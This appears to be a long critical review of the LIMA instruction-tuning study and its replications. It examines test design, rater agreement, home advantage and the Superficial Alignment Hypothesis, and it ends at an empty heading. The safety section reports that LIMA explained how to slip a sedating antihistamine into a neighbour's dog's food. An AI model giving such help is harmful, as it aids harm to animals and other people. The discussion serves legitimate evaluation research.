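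Success with 1,000 examples is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than failure would have been against it. A small set might teach a model the habits that raters notice most, while more training could still improve the model's knowledge and skills.

The hypothesis also leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and researchers still disagree about what would refute it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) discusses critics such as Lambert (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), who take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. They object that many tasks need far more training.

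Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a more precise version of the hypothesis. They measure a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that does it well. Their hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, this program becomes very short once it can use a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's weights. In one experiment, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the GSM8K mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%.

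More training still helped. The best GSM8K score they could reach with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after its developers' full post-training, which included GSM8K's own training problems. A little information can evidently improve a model a lot, but "almost entirely" may be too strong.

### A thousand training examples

The last column of the table is calculated from the average lengths, which are in tokens.

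| Source | Examples | Average prompt | Average answer | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 17% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 17% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 2% |
| Authors, Group A | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

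From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers took highly rated questions whose top answer scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer. In r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise and others write the story.

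The authors wrote the answers to their own 200 prompts in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it. *LIMA* mentions 250 handwritten examples in its introduction, but that total must include the 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, which the authors only edited.

The authors wrote the prompts for 20% of the training examples and 77% of the test set. The training data resembles the test set only in part, since most of it came from forum answers and how-to articles. But the authors' 200 examples may be enough for LIMA to pick up their format, if the hypothesis is right that a model needs only a few.

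### Two groups of authors

Group A and Group B each wrote 250 prompts, inspired by their own interests or their friends'. Of Group A's prompts, 200 went into the training data and 50 became a development set, which the researchers used to check their progress. They removed 20 "problematic" prompts from Group B's and used the other 230 for the test. The remaining 70 test prompts are titles of popular posts in r/AskReddit, where users ask each other questions. The researchers picked these by hand. They used them only for testing because the top answers in r/AskReddit are often unreliable.

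Having different people write the two sets of prompts guards against a known problem, which is that a model can do better on examples by writers whose work it was trained on. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a small number of people had written most of the examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a model's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by writers who had contributed nothing to its training data than on a random selection of questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases.

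To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30% of one writer's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse before because it hadn't learned that writer's habits. They recommended using separate writers for training and test sets, as the LIMA researchers later did.

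The effect may be smaller for LIMA. In a multiple-choice dataset, a writer's habits can reveal the right answer, but LIMA's test prompts have no right answer. LIMA could learn which requests its authors tend to make and how they like them answered.

Separate groups don't prevent this if their members think alike. *LIMA* acknowledges in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" before they wrote the prompts, and that the resulting "shared priors", or similar ideas about what to ask, are visible in the data.

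The published examples show how this could help. In one of Group A's training prompts, a researcher is afraid of being alone at their first conference. The authors' answer has a sympathetic opening, a list of tips and an encouraging last line. One test prompt is about how to help a bright six-year-old make friends. It shares almost no wording with the training prompt, but LIMA's answer has the same three parts.

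### Decisions made on the development prompts

Developers save several versions of a model during training and often use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, to choose one. Perplexity was a poor guide for LIMA because it got worse on held-out Stack Exchange examples as training continued, while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers improved. The researchers therefore used Group A's 50 development prompts to choose by hand among versions from between the fifth and tenth pass through the training data.

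The development prompts also influenced the training data. In early experiments, LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six training examples with such requirements, and the answers greatly improved.

Both decisions were a normal use of a development set, and neither involved the test prompts. But they fitted LIMA to what Group A wanted from a chatbot, which was probably close to what Group B wanted.

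The researchers used the test prompts in side experiments on training data. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, while training on up to 16 times as many examples made no clear difference. If these results influenced the choice of LIMA's training data, the test prompts were not fully held out. The grading instructions also reserve the top grade for answers organized with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so the grades partly measure formatting.

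### The preference study

The researchers compared the 65-billion-parameter LIMA with five rivals:

- Alpaca 65B, which they trained themselves by tuning the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples
- OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the study calls DaVinci003
- Google's chatbot Bard
- Anthropic's Claude
- GPT-4

Each model gave one answer to each prompt. Crowd workers saw two answers and had to imagine that they had asked the question. They could mark either answer as "significantly better" or say that neither was. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs with the same instructions.

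All columns except the last show the crowd workers' verdicts.

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Tie | Rival preferred | LIMA's win-or-tie rate | LIMA's score, ties as half | Same score, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 30.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 35.0% | 25.5% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54.5% | 65.5% |
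| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 63.5% | 73.5% |

The abstract emphasizes that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases. More than half of those cases were ties. On 300 prompts, that works out to about 54 wins, 75 ties and 171 losses. By the same measure, GPT-4's answers were equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases. Raters also preferred Bard to LIMA more often than the reverse, although LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred in 58% of cases. LIMA beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca.

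Calling these ties "equivalent" is also generous, because a rater who slightly preferred GPT-4's answer was supposed to say that neither was significantly better. A critical forum post from 2023, *MetaAI*, made this objection and estimated the results without ties. It assumed that the strength of raters' preferences follows a bell curve and that raters call a tie when their preference is weak. It estimated that LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 45% with Bard, close to its scores when ties count as half a win.

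### How well the raters agreed

The researchers measured agreement on 50 randomly chosen comparisons, using a score they call tie-discounted accuracy. For each comparison, two raters earn one point if they give the same verdict, half a point if only one of them calls a tie, and nothing if they choose opposite winners. For example, if two raters agree on six of ten comparisons, differ on three because only one of them calls a tie, and choose opposite winners on the last, their score is (6 + 1.5)/10, or 75%.

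Agreement was 82% between crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and authors, and 78% between authors. GPT-4's agreement was 78% with crowd workers and 79% with authors.

The half points inflate these percentages, so the raters agreed much less than 80% suggests. Two raters guessing at random, with the study's average mix of wins, ties and losses, would score about 53%, and a rater who called every comparison a tie would score about 61%. Agreement was still clearly better than chance.

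The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators. With 50 comparisons, the difference between 78% and 82% is only two points out of 50, so the sample was too small to reveal a modest difference between GPT-4 and people. In the full results, however, the two did differ. GPT-4 preferred LIMA to text-davinci-003 by 54% to 23%, a lead of 31 percentage points, while LIMA's lead among crowd workers was 9. GPT-4's tendency to favor long answers might explain some of this gap, since LIMA's training answers averaged nearly 700 tokens.

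### What the comparisons say about the hypothesis

Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B keeps the pretrained model the same. It shows that training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples can produce a chatbot that raters prefer to one trained on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples. But the two datasets also differ in the quality and length of their answers. Training on 52,000 carefully chosen examples might have worked even better, although the side experiments with the smaller model suggest that the gain might be small.

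The other rivals were pretrained differently from LIMA. GPT-4 may have won because it learned more in pretraining, because OpenAI aligned it better, or both. Its lead therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, and LIMA's 43% doesn't support it much. The study also didn't compare LIMA with untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't measure how much the 1,000 examples improved the ratings.

*MetaAI* also complains that the study included no standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which can leak into training data or contain bad questions. That is a fair defence of the study as a test of how much people like a chatbot, but the hypothesis is also about knowledge, which crowd workers judge poorly, as the Koala group's follow-up study showed. It would have been easy to test whether LIMA, Alpaca 65B and untuned LLaMA scored about the same on exam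 questions, as the hypothesis suggests they should.

A small experiment with conversations is better evidence for the hypothesis because it varies only the tuning data. LIMA was tuned on 1,000 single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training data and repeated the conversations with the same prompts. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples seem too few to have taught the model to converse from nothing. GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, a public copy of the data, has 1,030 training examples, evidently including these dialogues.

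The authors wrote ten of the dialogues and edited the rest, so this test may also have favored LIMA. Still, the improvement was large, and the new model did better in seven conversations and tied in three.

### Test prompts unlike the training data

The researchers also examined how closely the test resembled the training data. They picked 50 test prompts at random and graded LIMA's answers themselves. For 43 of these prompts, the training data included an example in a somewhat related format, such as a letter or a request for advice. The other seven had no related example, and the researchers added 13 more prompts of that kind to make 20.

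| Prompts | Fail | Pass | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random test prompts | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| 20 prompts without a related training example | 20% | 35% | 45% |

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concludes that the model performs about as well outside its training distribution as within it, and seems to generalize well. The results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit a model that does much better on prompts similar to its training data.

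The two rows overlap, because seven of the 50 random prompts are also among the 20 unfamiliar ones. The proper comparison is with the other 43, which are familiar, but the study doesn't list their results separately. At most four of the six failures in the random sample were on unfamiliar prompts, so between two and six were on familiar ones. LIMA therefore failed on between 5% and 14% of the familiar prompts, compared with 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Its failure rate on unfamiliar prompts was between about 1.4 and 4.3 times as high.

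The samples are also very small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars tends to make them too narrow when a test has few questions, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval is 8% to 42% for four failures on 20 prompts, and 6% to 24% for six failures on 50. For excellent answers, the intervals are 26% to 66% on the 20 prompts and 37% to 63% on the 50. A rough calculation suggests that the researchers would have needed about 325 prompts of each kind, more than the whole test set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12% and 20%.

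A sample of 20 is enough to rule out a collapse on unfamiliar formats. If LIMA had only memorised a few formats, it probably wouldn't have given nine excellent answers to prompts in other ones. One of its published answers is a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, mocking a Californian power company. The training data had no stand-up routines, though it included 150 pieces of creative writing.

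How unfamiliar such prompts are depends on how narrowly one defines a task. *LIMA* labels a request for a coffee shop's marketing plan as out of distribution because the training data had no marketing plans. The prompt lists the sections the plan should have, and one of the six training examples added after the early failures is a product page with three specified sections. The model had therefore been trained on the difficult part of the request, which is following a specified structure.

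The finding that 43 of 50 prompts had a related example is more informative. The interval for that share is 74% to 93%, so most prompts in the test set almost certainly called for familiar kinds of answer.

### Thirty sensitive prompts

The test set includes 30 potentially sensitive prompts, and the training data has 13 toxic or malicious prompts paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 test prompts, or 80%. It responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, which leaves 18 of the other 20. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to keep a neighbor's dog quiet at night by slipping something into its food, it explained how to give the dog a sedating antihistamine.

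*MetaAI* objects that the researchers ran this check only on LIMA. Without results for Claude or GPT-4, a reader can't tell whether 80% reflects a fairly safe model or easy prompts. The post also compares the researchers to amateur cryptographers, who can always invent a code they can't break themselves. The researchers did break their own model in six cases, which suggests that determined strangers would have found many more.

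### How much the separation achieved

The two-group design improved on the Koala and WizardLM studies. With separate writers, LIMA could at least avoid testing the model on one person's variations of a single idea. LIMA also disclosed the contact between the groups and reported the 43 related prompts. Without that information, this criticism would be mostly guesswork.

But the design separated people who worked together and had already been in contact, so it probably prevented near-copies better than it prevented a shared taste in questions and answers.

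Any resulting advantage would matter most against Alpaca, whose training prompts came from a different group and whose answers were typically short. It would matter less against GPT-4, Claude and Bard. LIMA notes that some of these products may have trained on millions of real user prompts, and those would have included many requests for recipes and advice on friendship.

Comparing LIMA's results on the 70 AskReddit prompts with its results on the authors' 230 would have been one way to measure the advantage, but the published results combine all 300. Strangers wrote the AskReddit prompts, which average 30 tokens, almost the same as the 31 for Group B's prompts. If LIMA had done as well against Alpaca on the strangers' prompts as on the authors', the case for generalization would have been much stronger.

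## LIMA's model and data retested by other groups

Researchers have retested LIMA in two ways. Some ran Meta's original 65-billion-parameter model on prompts its authors hadn't written, to see how good the chatbot was. Others trained new, smaller models on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared them with models trained on other data, to see whether the examples were as special as *LIMA* suggested and whether a thousand are enough.

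### The original model on AlpacaEval

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) report an AlpacaEval score for the original LIMA model in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. All eight worked at Meta and five had also written *LIMA*, so they were hardly outsiders. But they were presenting a competing model, Humpback, and had little reason to favor LIMA. None of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts came from LIMA's test set.

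Humpback started from 3,200 examples written by people. A model trained on these examples read passages of web text and wrote an instruction that each passage could answer. Another model rated the pairs of instructions and passages, and the researchers added the 42,000 or so highest-rated pairs to the training data.

| Model | Training examples | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.7% |
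| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.8% |
| Humpback 65B | 45,000 | 83.7% |
| Claude | – | 88.4% |
| ChatGPT | – | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | – | 95.3% |

LIMA, Guanaco and Humpback all started from the same LLaMA model and used no answers from a stronger chatbot. LIMA scored lowest of the three. A version of Guanaco half the size also scored higher than LIMA, at 66.0%. WizardLM's 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on a stronger chatbot's answers, scored 86.3%.

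LIMA still beat text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, which uses other people's prompts, with a score of 62.7%. It had scored 65.5% on its authors' prompts, with GPT-4 judging and ties counted as half. The drop is small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that the authors' prompts favored LIMA in this comparison. However, crowd workers had given LIMA only 54.5% on the original prompts, and AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether people would have preferred it on the new ones.

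Li and colleagues also ran a human comparison, in which raters preferred Humpback's answers to LIMA's. They chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants and, as in the original study, let them say that neither answer was significantly better. The prompts came from a pool of 1,130 that included LIMA's 300, so LIMA should have had some advantage.

Humpback may have had one too. Its developers set aside 256 prompts from this pool for development. They took none from AlpacaEval, which left only LIMA's 300 prompts and 64 by the developers, so at least 192 of the 256 must have been LIMA's.

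### A thousand long answers from Alpaca

LIMA's examples were carefully chosen and written. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether a much cruder method would do as well. They kept the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. They did not select for quality, and ChatGPT had rated most of these examples only 3.5 out of 5.

The researchers, who worked at the Swiss university EPFL, trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on the long Alpaca examples and another on LIMA's 1,000, with the same settings. They then used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, and it scored each answer out of ten. They repeated the comparison with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

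Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the long-Alpaca model, called a tie, or preferred the LIMA-data model.

| Prompt set | Prompts | GPT-4 judging | PaLM 2 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 53 / 18 / 29 | 57 / 18 / 25 |
| WizardLM | 218 | 44 / 24 / 32 | 40 / 27 / 33 |
| Koala | 180 | 47 / 23 / 30 | 48 / 27 / 25 |
| Vicuna | 80 | 41 / 32 / 27 | 45 / 26 / 29 |
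| LIMA | 300 | 46 / 28 / 26 | 42 / 34 / 24 |

The long-Alpaca model won on all five sets with both judges. On LIMA's own prompts, GPT-4's percentages work out to about 138 wins, 84 ties and 78 losses for the long-Alpaca model.

### Looking for a home advantage on LIMA's prompts

A home advantage comes from the training data, so it should carry over to new models trained on that data. The LIMA-data model learned from Group A's 200 examples, and Group B wrote most of the test prompts. If the resemblance between those examples and the prompts helps, the model should do better on LIMA's prompts than on the other four sets.

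Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on the 1,000 longest answers in WizardLM's Evol-Instruct data, which allows a second check. The table gives the LIMA-data model's score against each rival, calculated from the published percentages with each tie counted as half a win.

| Rival's training data | Judge | LIMA's 300 prompts | Other 730 prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest Alpaca answers | GPT-4 | 40.0% | 41.2% | −1.2 |
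| Longest Alpaca answers | PaLM 2 | 41.0% | 39.7% | +1.3 |
| Longest Evol-Instruct answers | GPT-4 | 42.5% | 31.4% | +11.1 |
| Longest Evol-Instruct answers | PaLM 2 | 40.0% | 36.7% | +3.3 |

The comparison with the long-Alpaca model shows no sign of a home advantage. In the comparison with the Evol-Instruct model, GPT-4's verdicts show a difference of 11 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With PaLM 2 as the judge of the same two models, the difference was only 3 points, which could be chance.

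Some of the other 730 prompts might have favored the rivals. The Self-Instruct prompts resemble Alpaca's training data, which was also the starting point for Evol-Instruct, and the WizardLM prompts may resemble the Evol-Instruct data. But when both sets are left out and LIMA's prompts are compared only with Koala's and Vicuna's, GPT-4's result against the Evol-Instruct model stays at about 11 points, while PaLM 2's falls to about 1.

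LIMA's prompts may therefore have helped models trained on its data against some rivals, at least when GPT-4 was the judge, but those models still never won.

### Larger and stronger base models

According to the abstract of *Long Is More for Alignment*, long answers "consistently outperform" more sophisticated selection methods, but this was not true for every base model. The percentages below are averages over the five prompt sets, in the same order as before.

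| Base model | GPT-4 judging | PaLM 2 judging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46 / 25 / 28 | 47 / 27 / 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 / 22 / 34 | 43 / 27 / 30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 36 / 20 / 44 | 33 / 28 / 40 |

With Llama-2-13B, the largest of the three, LIMA's data won according to both judges. The original LIMA model was five times as large, and the study does not show whether long Alpaca answers would have beaten LIMA's examples at that size. Small models may also need more examples; the side experiments in *LIMA* on a 7-billion-parameter model used at least 2,000.

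The researchers then had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the long Alpaca answers. On all three base models, the versions trained on the rewritten answers beat those trained on LIMA's data, winning about 60% of comparisons and losing about 20% on average. This test no longer isolates the effect of length, because a stronger model had improved the answers being compared with LIMA's human-written ones.

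The datasets' scores are much closer on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The AlpacaEval 2.0 percentages are low because this newer version compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Base model and test | LIMA's 1,000 | Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | All 52,000 from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2.74% | 3.16% | 2.74% |
| Llama-2-7B, MT-Bench | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 6.76% | 7.13% | 3.42% |
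| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 6.18 | 5.80 | 5.35 |
| Llama-2-13B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.64% | 4.80% | 3.90% |
| Llama-2-13B, MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.32 | 5.40 |

LIMA's data beat the full Alpaca dataset in four of the six rows, tied in one and lost in one. This is decent outside support for *LIMA*'s finding that 1,000 chosen examples can produce a better chatbot than 52,000 ordinary ones. But LIMA's examples did no better overall than the thousand longest from Alpaca, which took almost no effort to select.

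### Did longer answers win the comparison?

Since model judges favor length, a model trained on long answers might win just by writing more. LIMA's training answers were twice as long as those in the long-Alpaca set, averaging 531 tokens against 257. But on the 1,030 test prompts, the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length, 225 tokens for the long-Alpaca model and 212 for the LIMA-data model. Zhao and colleagues, who made these measurements, concluded that length was not the main reason for the win.

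That seems right for these prompts, since 13 extra tokens is about one short sentence. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, the long-Alpaca model's answers were a third longer.

The Mistral-7B comparison is better evidence on the effect of length, because the long-Alpaca model won with shorter answers than the LIMA-data model (184 tokens against 208). With Llama-2-13B, the LIMA-data model wrote the longer answers and won. Length may have helped in some of these comparisons, but it can't explain all of them.

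The researchers also ran more direct checks. In one, they prevented models trained on other versions of the Alpaca data from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The long-Alpaca model still beat those models. In another, they let one of their models write up to twice as much. Its answers grew by more than a third, but its AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell by 0.05 points.

When told to ignore length, people also preferred the long-Alpaca model to one trained on the full Alpaca dataset, in 71% of 425 judgements. None of these additional checks included LIMA's data, so the finding that long Alpaca answers beat LIMA's examples still depends entirely on model judges.

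The judges may have disliked flaws like those in one published answer to a prompt asking for a five-day trip through Switzerland starting in Basel. The LIMA-data model lists the same restaurant in Basel several times, repeats "City Tour" five times among one day's activities, and breaks off before the fifth day. The long-Alpaca model covers all five days in readable paragraphs, although it recommends a cheese that does not exist.

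### Exam questions before and after tuning

Zhao and colleagues also tested new models, trained on LIMA's examples, on the kind of benchmarks that *MetaAI* had found missing from the original study. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B before and after tuning. ARC has school science questions, and Winogrande tests common sense by asking what a word in a sentence refers to.

| Training data | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande |
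|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 73.7 |
| LIMA's 1,000 | 46.7 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 71.8 |
| Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | 45.7 | 56.1 | 44.2 | 70.4 |
| All 52,000 from Alpaca | 47.0 | 53.9 | 40.3 | 71.8 |

None of the three datasets changed the MMLU score by more than a point, which fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. A commenter on *MetaAI* had expected this and argued that such tests are of little use for measuring alignment. LIMA's data raised the average over the four tests by 2.8 points, mostly because the TruthfulQA score rose.

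Zhao and colleagues read the results differently, arguing that instruction tuning can improve factual performance if the examples are well chosen. But they also assume that all the models have the same knowledge, because they share a base model, and they attribute the gains to better use of that knowledge. This is fairly close to the view in the LIMA paper.

The researchers left out HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks *MetaAI* had recommended, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag and LIMA's training data both draw on wikiHow and share some articles, including "How to get a free room upgrade in las vegas?" The LIMA-data model scored suspiciously well on HellaSwag. Evidently, an outside benchmark can also favor a model if it uses the same website as the model's training data.

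Humpback's results suggest that much of an apparent gain in knowledge can be a matter of format. Tuning on 45,000 examples raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score from 54.8% to 59.0% when the models saw only the question. But untuned LLaMA reached 63.4% when the prompt included five solved questions.

### Matching the training data to the test

In *LIMIT* (2023), Jha, Havens and colleagues trained MosaicML's MPT-7B and MPT-30B models on LIMA's data and on other instruction datasets. They tested the resulting models on a large collection of benchmarks, including MMLU, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers.

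The two kinds of test favored different training data. The researchers suspected that LIMA's long, friendly answers were a poor match for benchmark questions, so they also trained models on 1,000 to 5,000 examples from datasets closer in style to the benchmarks. GPT-4 rated these models' answers poorly. Combining 1,000 of these examples with LIMA's 1,000 improved results on both kinds of test.

Jha and colleagues describe their results as a replication of LIMA, and the results do support the claim that a small dataset can be enough. They also show that whether it is enough depends on the test, since a thousand examples can teach a model to give the kind of answer that scores well on one evaluation without preparing it for another.

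### When more examples help

Zhao and colleagues found further support for the idea that a model needs few examples. Llama-2-7B scored 3.74 on MT-Bench after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, the same as after training on all 52,000. Mistral-7B scored 6.97 after training on the longest 1,000 examples from OpenHermes, a newer dataset of about a million, and 7.22 after training on the full dataset. The researchers chose those 1,000 from all of the dataset's sources to keep them varied.

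Li and colleagues, including the five former LIMA authors, reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained LLaMA-7B on datasets of different sizes and fitted the results to

w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate against text-davinci-003, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. A higher α means that the win rate rises faster as the dataset grows. They estimated α at 2.86 for LIMA's data, 4.43 for Open Assistant, the human-written collection behind Guanaco, and 6.95 for Humpback's. The same proportional increase in examples therefore raised the win rate about 2.4 times as much with Humpback's data as with LIMA's. LIMA's figure is rough, because the researchers used sizes from 100 to 51,200 and only the two smallest, 100 and 800, fit within a dataset of 1,000.

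Humpback was still improving at 40,000 examples, in both the 7-billion and the 65-billion-parameter versions. Adding web examples without selecting for quality did not help. These results support *LIMA*'s claim that quality matters, but contradict the idea that a model stops benefiting after a few thousand good examples. In *LIMA*'s experiments, 16 times as much data had made no clear difference, but all of it came from Stack Exchange. *LIMA* had warned that more data might help if the prompts also became more varied, and Humpback's web data probably was more varied.

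Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) report the main opposing result on reasoning in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on tests with right answers. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions followed a power law, with each doubling of the examples improving results by about the same factor. A model's style stopped changing after as few as 100 examples, but its reasoning kept improving. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

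This can be reconciled with the MMLU results. Recalling a fact and solving a problem in several steps are different skills, and a model may need much more training to solve problems.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) separates supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from reinforcement learning, two stages of training that *LIMA* had grouped together as alignment. SFT, the method LIMA used, trains a model on example answers. In experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a minimal amount of SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct results, then improved the model's reasoning. The researchers expect larger models to need even fewer examples, but they tested only OLMo-2-1B.

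If that pattern holds, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" was largely right about example answers but too sweeping about alignment as a whole. The paper took LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 as evidence that reinforcement learning adds little. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to give answers that people liked, not to solve problems with checkable results.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also support the hypothesis by citing work in which researchers adapted pretrained models to complex tasks by changing only a few parameters or using only a well-designed prompt. Neither this work nor their own experiments show that further training adds little.

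### Claims that rest on the 300 prompts alone

The comparisons with GPT-4, Claude and Bard used LIMA's own prompts, including the one in which LIMA was reported to match or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases. AlpacaEval gives indirect evidence about GPT-4 and Claude, which both did far better than LIMA against text-davinci-003. Li and colleagues do not list a score for Bard, so their results offer no similar evidence about it.

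LIMA's lead over the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca was also measured only on these prompts, although the tests of smaller models make it believable. *LIMA*'s grades for individual answers have less support. Its findings on answer quality, unfamiliar requests and safety all come from small samples of the authors' own test set. The later studies trained new models or compared LIMA with rivals, and none regraded the original model's answers.

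## Use of the three sets by other researchers

Other researchers soon began testing their own models on the Koala, WizardLM and LIMA prompts. This removes the usual source of home advantage, because the people who chose the prompts no longer have a model in the comparison. But the Koala set still has hardly any coding questions, the WizardLM set still has an artificial balance of difficulty, and none of the three sets has follow-up questions.

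### Koala prompts in AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues assembled AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for AlpacaFarm, a system for developing chatbots with simulated human feedback. They combined 156 prompts from Koala, 188 from Open Assistant and 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data with the Self-Instruct and Vicuna sets. They used none from the WizardLM or LIMA test sets.

They wanted the mixture to resemble real use, so they were guided by what visitors had asked Alpaca's public demo, though they couldn't publish those requests for privacy reasons. To check the mixture, they picked 200 of the requests by hand, leaving out any that were unsafe, contained personal information or asked about the chatbot itself. They then scored 11 systems on both sets of prompts. The win rates on the two sets correlated closely, with an r² of 0.97 out of a possible 1.

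This check is less convincing than it appears from the number alone. Requests from the demo had already guided the choice of mixture, so they weren't an independent test of it. The systems ranged from untuned LLaMA, which won 11% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, to GPT-4, which won 79%, and almost any sensible set of prompts would rank those two correctly. The correlation between the two rankings was lower, at 0.90, so some systems changed places. The same simulated judges scored the answers to both sets, so a bias towards long answers would not have shown up as a difference between them.

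Koala's own prompts make up 19% of the 805 prompts, so a win rate 10 points higher on them than on the rest would raise its overall score by only 1.9 points. But Koala-All had also trained on Alpaca's examples, which resemble the Self-Instruct prompts, and on Anthropic's data. Counting all three sources, 537 of the prompts, or 67%, are of a kind it had trained on.

AlpacaEval is a cleaner test for WizardLM. WizardLM's training prompts began as Alpaca's, so the Self-Instruct prompts somewhat resemble the training data of both models, but this gives WizardLM no obvious advantage over Alpaca.

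### Absolute ratings in HELM Instruct

In February 2024, Stanford CRFM used Koala's prompts as one of seven sources in HELM Instruct. The others were Self-Instruct, Vicuna, Open Assistant, two Anthropic datasets and a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts. The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from each source that had more than 100. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and a model from Cohere.

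Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. A long answer could therefore score well on completeness and poorly on conciseness, while a pairwise vote would have required raters to pick one answer overall. The researchers compared ratings from crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, crowd workers from Scale AI, GPT-4 and Claude. Each platform supplied two ratings per answer.

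The evaluators agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.72 over all criteria. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those from Mechanical Turk and 0.56 with those from Scale, while Claude's correlations were 0.50 and 0.48. Agreement was weakest on conciseness and understandability. The model judges gave most answers full marks for understandability, but they gave lower marks than people did for conciseness.

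GPT-4's correlations with the two crowds rose to 0.85 and 0.90 when the researchers averaged the ratings within each source. A model judge can therefore be a decent substitute for people when it rates hundreds of answers, but its rating of a single answer is much less reliable. This is a reason to distrust results for small groups of prompts, such as those for WizardLM's individual skills.

The Koala prompts couldn't favour their collectors in this study, because Koala wasn't among the models tested. But the study had a different conflict of interest, because GPT-4 and Claude were among both the evaluators and the models evaluated. GPT-4 had the highest score in 16 of the 28 combinations of source and evaluator, so the winner depended on the prompts, the evaluator or both. The raw results, hosted by Stanford NLP, include 16 folders for the Koala prompts, one for each pairing of model and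 evaluator. Anyone could use them to check whether the models rank differently on these prompts.

### AlpaGasus on four prompt sets

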